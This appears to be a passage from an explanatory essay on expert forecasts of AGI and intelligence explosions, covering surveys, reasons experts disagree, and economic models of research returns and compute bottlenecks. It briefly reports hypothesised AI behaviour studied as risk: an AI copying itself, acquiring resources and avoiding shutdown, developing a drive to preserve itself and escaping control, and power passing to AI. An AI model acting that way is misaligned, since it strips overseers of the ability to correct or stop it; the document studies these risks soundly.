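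The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs a larger project that surveys experts monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that these experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. The panel's "median expert" is therefore not the median AI researcher, and its results may differ from those of AI Impacts because the two surveyed different mixes of people.

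An early result from the panel shows how easily a summary can misstate a forecast. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* wrongly reported as a "23% chance" that the scenario would happen.

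titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained why that was wrong. Suppose a panelist is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and most of the others "moderate". The correct answer to the question is 23%, but this panelist sees almost no chance that "rapid" will be the majority view. The institute later issued a correction. One commenter on titotal's post also thought the baseline scenario was already so ambitious that it could have pulled the panelists' answers upwards.

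In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed a set of questions around the idea that AI-driven AI research could cause an explosion in capabilities. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked for forecasts of measurable things, such as scores on a hard programming test, the hiring of junior staff and the building of data centers. These forecasts are easy to check, but someone still has to work out what they imply about an explosion.

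The panel forecast timelines again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For this round, the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human to run. The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also estimated when that would happen, assuming it did.

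The results appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, assuming it happened, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would come in 2039 or earlier. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and their other figures suggest that the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from two answers, and they don't represent any individual's forecast.

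This definition is much narrower than "every task", because it leaves out physical work. It also depends on experts agreeing that the system has arrived, which could take longer than building it. It does not cover what happens after the system arrives, so a person who thinks AGI will arrive in 2050 may expect either a fast or a slow takeoff.

A month later, the same panel gave high estimates of danger because the Forecasting Research Institute had set a low threshold. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. These figures don't contradict the 5% median for extinction, because a disaster can meet the institute's threshold and leave civilisation almost untouched.

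Forecasts can also go out of date within months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the earliest dates in his group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected this in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They changed their minds after seeing a new estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The panelists who answered in the spring did not have that estimate and might answer differently now.

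### Support for safety research

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it already did. They defined safety research as work mainly intended to reduce the risks of AI systems, including making algorithms easier for people to understand, studying long-term threats to human survival, and policy research. About 70% thought it should be prioritised more, compared with 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

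That is strong support for a broad category, but respondents were less enthusiastic about starting on alignment early. They also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would carry out a request to the letter, even if the result was not what people intended. This is close to the problem MIRI set out to solve. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on *today* than other AI problems.

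More than half of those asked also thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can think the public worries about the wrong things and still want more safety research.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 were split on the speed of AI development. Slower progress over the next five years would make 35% most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers may have become more cautious, but the two surveys used different questions, so it is risky to infer a trend from them.

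Researchers who want much more safety research might still not support small independent teams. They might prefer university departments, government institutes or groups inside the frontier laboratories, and consider a dozen independent theorists a waste of money. Kruel asked about the need for safety work, and Grace and colleagues asked about its priority, but neither asked who should do it. No published survey of AI researchers seems to have asked directly whether small dedicated teams are a useful response, so the 70% cannot settle that question either way.

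## Finding out why they disagree

Surveys can measure how far apart AI researchers are, but they usually don't show why. Five causes are worth checking for. People may have different evidence, or they may interpret the same evidence with different models of how AI research works. They may define the terms differently. They may have a career or financial interest in one answer. Or they may have held their views first and then joined a group that shared them.

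The right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. It makes sense to defer to people who have better evidence, and to be more careful with people who gain from being believed. Agreement within a group also counts for less if people joined because they already held the view, as many safety researchers did.

| Possible cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Different evidence | Ask both sides what AI can do today, then show them the same data and see whether they move closer together |
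| Different models | Ask both sides to assume the same fact, such as AI writing all of a laboratory's code, and to forecast what follows |
| Different definitions | Replace the disputed word with an event that anyone could observe, and see whether the gap shrinks |
| Different incentives | Compare public statements with anonymous answers, and see whether people's views change when their jobs do |
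| Self-selection | Find out what people believed before they joined the group |

Several causes of disagreement can affect the same person. An employee of an AI company may see unreleased models, own shares in the company and have taken the job because they had long believed in an intelligence explosion.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers to explain their views in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, including critical ones, and eight through workshops at two large AI conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom they asked to suggest people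 who might disagree with the participants' own views. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier laboratories, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, mostly for technical reasons such as limited computing power, so at least 11 people must have held both views. The views are compatible because two common worries about automated research could come true without an intelligence explosion. The most common, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. Seventeen transcripts, many of them the same ones, mention the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only one or two participants rejected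 recursive self-improvement altogether (the paper gives both numbers).

The clearest split was over how research would be automated. Researchers at frontier laboratories mostly thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several thought conceptual breakthroughs would be needed. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one laboratory researcher disliked the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change.

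The interviewers gave everyone the same definition of an intelligence explosion, so different definitions probably don't explain much of the split between laboratories and universities.

### How the two sides explain each other

People with experience at AI labs tended to attribute the disagreement to what they had seen there. One former lab researcher pointed to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". He said people inside the companies remember sceptics' arguments from two and four years earlier turning out to be false. Current employees said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work, with their leaders' encouragement. One found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of the subject than many politicians.

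Academics described a culture of scepticism, shaped by decades of broken promises about AI and by peer review, which rewards criticism. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory researcher thought academics might even lose funding for doing so. If they are right, some academics who take the idea seriously will keep quiet, and published academic opinion will be more sceptical than what academics believe.

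The more sceptical participants replied that laboratories answer to investors instead of reviewers, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Participants at the laboratories acknowledged that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them.

Self-selection could produce much of the split by itself. Suppose a university department has 100 researchers, 30 of whom expect an intelligence explosion. If 20 of those 30 leave to found a laboratory, everyone at the laboratory expects an explosion, while the share in the department falls from 30% to about 13%. The two groups now have very different views, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

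Joe Carlsmith, for example, took AI risk seriously years before he worked at Anthropic, so his salary there can't explain how he came to his views, though it might make them harder to give up. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, full-time in 2019 to work on a team that investigated the possibility of "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He later led the team, and in November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude.

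Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and was now public and worth $1 trillion. Employees of such a company have a financial reason to think that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and perhaps also that their employer can be trusted with it.

Critics sometimes treat warnings about AI as advertising. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to a *Nature* editorial that suggested fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The reply points out that leading scientists such as Stuart Russell share the concern, and that *Nature* had no comparable expertise behind its dismissal. A motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. Company profits are also a poor explanation for the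 views of people who don't work for the companies.

The interviews are a weak test of the incentive theory. Participants were anonymous, so they had less reason to promote their employers, but the split appeared anyway. The four people who had left frontier laboratories held mixed views about the route to automated research. That might mean that people become more sceptical once they no longer depend on a laboratory, or that doubters are more likely to leave, but four people are far too few to tell.

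There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on these interviews. The sample wasn't random, and many participants had already published on closely related subjects. Only one in seven invitees took part. The first author worked out the themes and tagged the transcripts alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have tagged them the same way. The team had Claude classify the answers for the charts that compare the groups' views on the route and on the size of the risk.

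### Testing whether evidence explains the gap

If laboratory staff expect more of AI because they have seen more, we might expect them to disagree with outsiders about what it can do now. Anthropic's surveys allow a partial check. In August 2026 the company asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its staff mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities.

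They disagreed sharply about the future, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The table includes two further figures from the Korean summary, one for the share of working time and one for economic growth.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
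| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Median US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference between the figures.

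In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups have similar models of the labour market but put different numbers into them. The researchers attribute the difference to the groups' different experiences of AI.

Anthropic's staff work in unusual conditions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with employees ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Two people can agree on what a model can do and still have very different ideas of how useful it is if only one of them works beside dozens of agents all day. That person has also watched the change happen, which makes it easier to imagine the trend continuing.

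But staff also chose to work at Anthropic, and many presumably gain if it succeeds. The survey can't separate the effects of these factors from those of experience with AI. It would be better to compare staff with people who use AI just as heavily at companies that don't build it. If both groups expected as much from AI, experience would be the likely cause. The survey also compared staff with the general public, so it doesn't explain why academic AI researchers are more sceptical.

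The difference between the evidence available to AI companies and to outsiders may grow. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep internal any models that can do AI research, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies keep these models internal, outsiders would be judging progress from older or weaker ones.

### Whether sceptics have missed the arguments

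Safety researchers sometimes suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who made up about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed. Instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, is central to the case for danger. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. The alignment problem was more familiar, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

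Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control. People in the first cluster tended to know less about safety research. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

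Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, but the correlations could easily have other explanations. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. And about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their work and were worried anyway.

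An experiment within the survey gives more direct evidence. Field randomly assigned each person a short text: a passage by Russell on alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their views hardly changed, and no text had a statistically significant effect. However, only 87 people reached the final part, roughly 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes. The experiment could have detected a large change in views but not a modest one.

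### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended most of the worried group.

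The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's position. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

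| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree, since by the end each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

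The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would be answered by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the other group would be reassured if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

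This is less hopeless than it sounds, because it is partly a result of arithmetic. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% × 1% is 0.1%. The 5% is also an average over the possible answers, and the likely answers tend to be unsurprising. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated a fairly good question with a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Even the rise to 3.4%, which more than triples the estimate, would hardly close the gap with someone at 25%.

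Changing the question made far more difference. When the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Both groups also thought it very likely (90% and 88%) that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100. But the sceptics' median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly power would pass to AI and whether this would kill people.

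The strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the remaining disagreement. A takeover that left billions of people alive would not count, and one worried participant lowered an estimate partly because they had come to think takeover was more likely than extinction. But the groups still disagreed widely when asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 1% and 32%.

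People can mean different things even by the word "chance". *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain this. Suppose one side definitely has a star, three sides might have one, and two definitely don't. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asked whether a star *could* come up might answer 4/6. Similarly, a sceptic may report only the danger that the evidence establishes, while a worried person may report the danger that it doesn't rule out. Asking each of them for both numbers would show whether they really disagree.

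Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Worried participants gave such arguments more weight, and they started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans arrived on a new continent. Each group thought it would be highly informative if its own peers changed their minds by 2030. This may be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually change their minds for a reason. But it also means that a group can stay in agreement for years if everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

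Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side giving in. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scientists who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The two AI groups were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they are further apart than two typical researchers.

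### What each side would count as evidence

Researchers who disagree about automated AI research can often explain away the same facts. CSET held a closed workshop on the subject in July 2025, with participants from frontier laboratories, government, universities and civil society. Most agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing. But Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported that participants often talked past each other because they had different models in mind:

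- Each improvement helps AI automate more research, so progress keeps accelerating.
- AI automates more and more research, but the results are too small to keep the process going, and progress levels off.
- AI automates some tasks completely, but progress can go no faster than the tasks that still need people.
- Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

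Somebody who holds the first model and somebody who holds the third can look at the same observation and both feel confirmed:

| Observation | Someone who expects rapid progress | Someone who expects a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard | The software tools are poor, and performance will jump once they improve | AI still lacks general intelligence |
| AI automates a growing share of research tasks | Each automated task speeds up the automation of the next | These tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so AI will soon reach the hard ones |
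| No serious bottleneck has appeared yet | There may not be one | It has not begun to matter yet |

Some observations would be harder to explain away. Participants suggested watching whether AI can reliably finish projects that take people months, cope with vague instructions and changing circumstances, and learn new skills as it works. Success at all of these would undermine the view that AI can automate only neat, easily checked tasks. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard began to fall faster, that would be evidence that automation was speeding up progress. If human researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work, that would favour the fourth model.

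However, clear evidence about the most advanced research skills might appear only shortly before AI could do the whole job of research. Toner and colleagues described a ladder of skills that runs from engineering through experiments and new ideas to choosing a research strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They therefore proposed watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

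They also separated the automation of AI research from its effects elsewhere. Some participants thought an AI good enough to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could run a factory or develop a drug. Someone with the second view can accept an intelligence explosion inside an AI lab and still expect everyone else to have time to react. Measuring how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar task would help settle this disagreement.

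Recent evidence from Anthropic shows how hard it is to choose between the models. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff while its agents worked more hours and its output per person rose. A person who expects an explosion could say that AI has taken over junior work and is moving up to more senior work. But human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees had turned to "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents, as the fourth model predicts. It would help if both sides wrote down now what they expect to happen to this new work. If agents take over most of it within a year or two, the fourth model will look much weaker.

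## Testing the argument for a fast takeoff

Good's argument didn't specify how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Researchers now try to estimate its speed by treating AI research like any other research industry, where people's effort improves a product, except that in AI the product may eventually be able to do the research.

### The returns to research effort

Software efficiency is how much an AI company gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. The model behind the current debate assumes that AI already does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that three things then happen:

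- Research effort raises software efficiency.
- Higher efficiency enlarges the automated workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers.
- New ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last.

Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this balance. *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (everything researchers have put in so far) doubles. The threshold follows in a few steps:

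1. By definition, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*.
2. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*).
3. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before.
4. After each doubling, the workforce is twice as large.
5. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

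When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.79 times | The same | 1.35 times |
| First three doublings | 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months | 6, 6 and 6 months | 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months |
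| Time for five doublings (32-fold) | 20 months | 30 months | 59 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 26 months | 5 years | 27 years |

At *r* = 1.5, even an endless series of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. But the formula describes progress only until limits on experiment speed and efficiency matter, so it doesn't show that AI would become infinitely capable in month 29. The twentieth doubling of the whole field's efficiency would take about two days, and later doublings would have to take minutes and then seconds, but experiments take longer than that. Efficiency also has physical limits, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumed room for a further million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold gain, which is 20 to 53 doublings.

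### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on whether this loop could run away in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They first estimated how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

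For *r*, Chan and colleagues relied on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues inferred that progress could become ten times as fast as it is today within about 1.5 years of full automation.

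Their calculation defines *r* as λ divided by β, where λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any given moment and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (The table above sets λ to 1.) Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last (2^(1.01 − 1.40) ≈ 0.76). Chan and colleagues started from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

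A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers usually get in each other's way or duplicate work, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. So even someone who trusts the estimates of *r* should be unsure by a factor of two or more how long the speed-up will take.

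### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Ho and Whitfill compared the pace of software progress with the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two areas were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or progress that fizzles out.

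Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, language models use techniques from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out the work behind those techniques. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each area, not yearly figures. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from having more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which would make the estimates too low.

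Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so it doubled slightly less often than the input did, which makes *r* about 0.96.

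That result depends heavily on the threefold estimate of past progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates, including 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year for all software progress together. Putting those into the same calculation gives an *r* of about 1.1 and 2.0, respectively.

Efficiency is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would probably change little. If smarter AI researchers are worth far more than additional ones, the real returns could be higher than *r* indicates. But intelligence may be growing more slowly than efficiency, which would lower the real returns.

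### Whether experiments need more computing power

A researcher with a new idea usually has to train models to find out whether it works. In a software intelligence explosion, a vastly larger workforce would share roughly the same number of chips. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists call the relevant number the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, research labour and computing are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips can make up for it by designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like trucks and drivers, and adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

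In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Companies would do this if computing could replace researchers, and the resulting estimate of σ was about 2.6.

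Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the same data gave a σ of about −0.1. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

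Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for ten near-frontier experiments a year. A thousand times as many researchers could plan those experiments better, but they could not run more of them. More efficient algorithms would not raise the number either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and for the frontier run in the same proportion. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the familiar *r* > 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become so much *easier* to find that even a fixed team of humans could set one off, which is hard to believe.

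The data are too poor to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed much, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio would not alter σ if it stayed constant, but it is hard to be confident that it did when the ratio is uncertain even for one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, their figure of 2.6 also fell to 0.9, just below the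 dividing line.

Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If they kept getting better at this, the same chips would support more useful experiments, easing the bottleneck. But some improvements only show their value at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of changes like this may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models might discard its best ideas.

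A bottleneck can also allow a very large speed-up. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, which is a year's progress every 12 days. If labour and computing start with equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up is about 1,000-fold at a σ of 0.91, but only 4-fold at 0.67 and 2-fold at 0.5.

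These maximums shouldn't be taken too literally. For a company with all of today's chips and one slow researcher, the formula with a σ of 0.83 would imply that no workforce, however brilliant, could make progress more than about 30 times as fast as that one person, which is absurd. The maximum depends on whether the company is already short of labour or chips, and nobody has measured this well.

Ho and Whitfill also considered the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, a growing workforce has only a third of the effect, so every estimate of *r* must be divided by three, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. This correction alone removes the runaway acceleration from Chan and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that computing is not a bottleneck.

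Even then, full automation could cause a burst of rapid progress. If the workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger, research input would rise tenfold, the cube root of 1,000. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every six months, λ is 1 and *r* was 1.2 before the correction. The first doubling then takes about 18 days, and each later one takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The first five take about seven months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. Progress slows from the start, so an *r* below 1 rules out a runaway process, but it doesn't rule out every fast takeoff.

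### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI companies have trained their models on much of the text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this shortage by having a model make many attempts and training it on the ones that pass an automatic check. AI research suits this approach because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure whether the result improved, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive experiments.

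In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in fields with checkable answers.

The argument is weaker when it extends from AI research to every other field, as some participants in the CSET workshop argued. Cunningham and colleagues add that the narrow capabilities an AI needs to improve algorithms could accelerate even if a lack of data held back the broader capabilities useful across the economy.

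Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI researchers make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but it can't fall much further until someone makes the other step cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

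The usual reply is that AI will learn to do the remaining tasks too. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that when AI workers are plentiful but people still have to do some of the work, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth trails off. AI can offset this slowdown if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. This argument is sound in principle, but Chan and colleagues could find no data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress.

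### Long training runs and the shape of growth

Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and a larger workforce doesn't by itself make them finish sooner. But developers can keep improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the next run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could achieve.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worked out how such delays affect the shape of growth. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". Suppose AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, the faster AI doubles it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if the generation time has a minimum, even an hour, only a finite number fit into any period, so capability can't reach infinity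 by a fixed date, no matter how much each round adds.

Growth can still accelerate enormously. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would keep getting faster without ever becoming infinite. In the simple equation that many researchers use, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity at some date. Ord showed that this comes from the equation and isn't a general truth. (He uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is still 1.)

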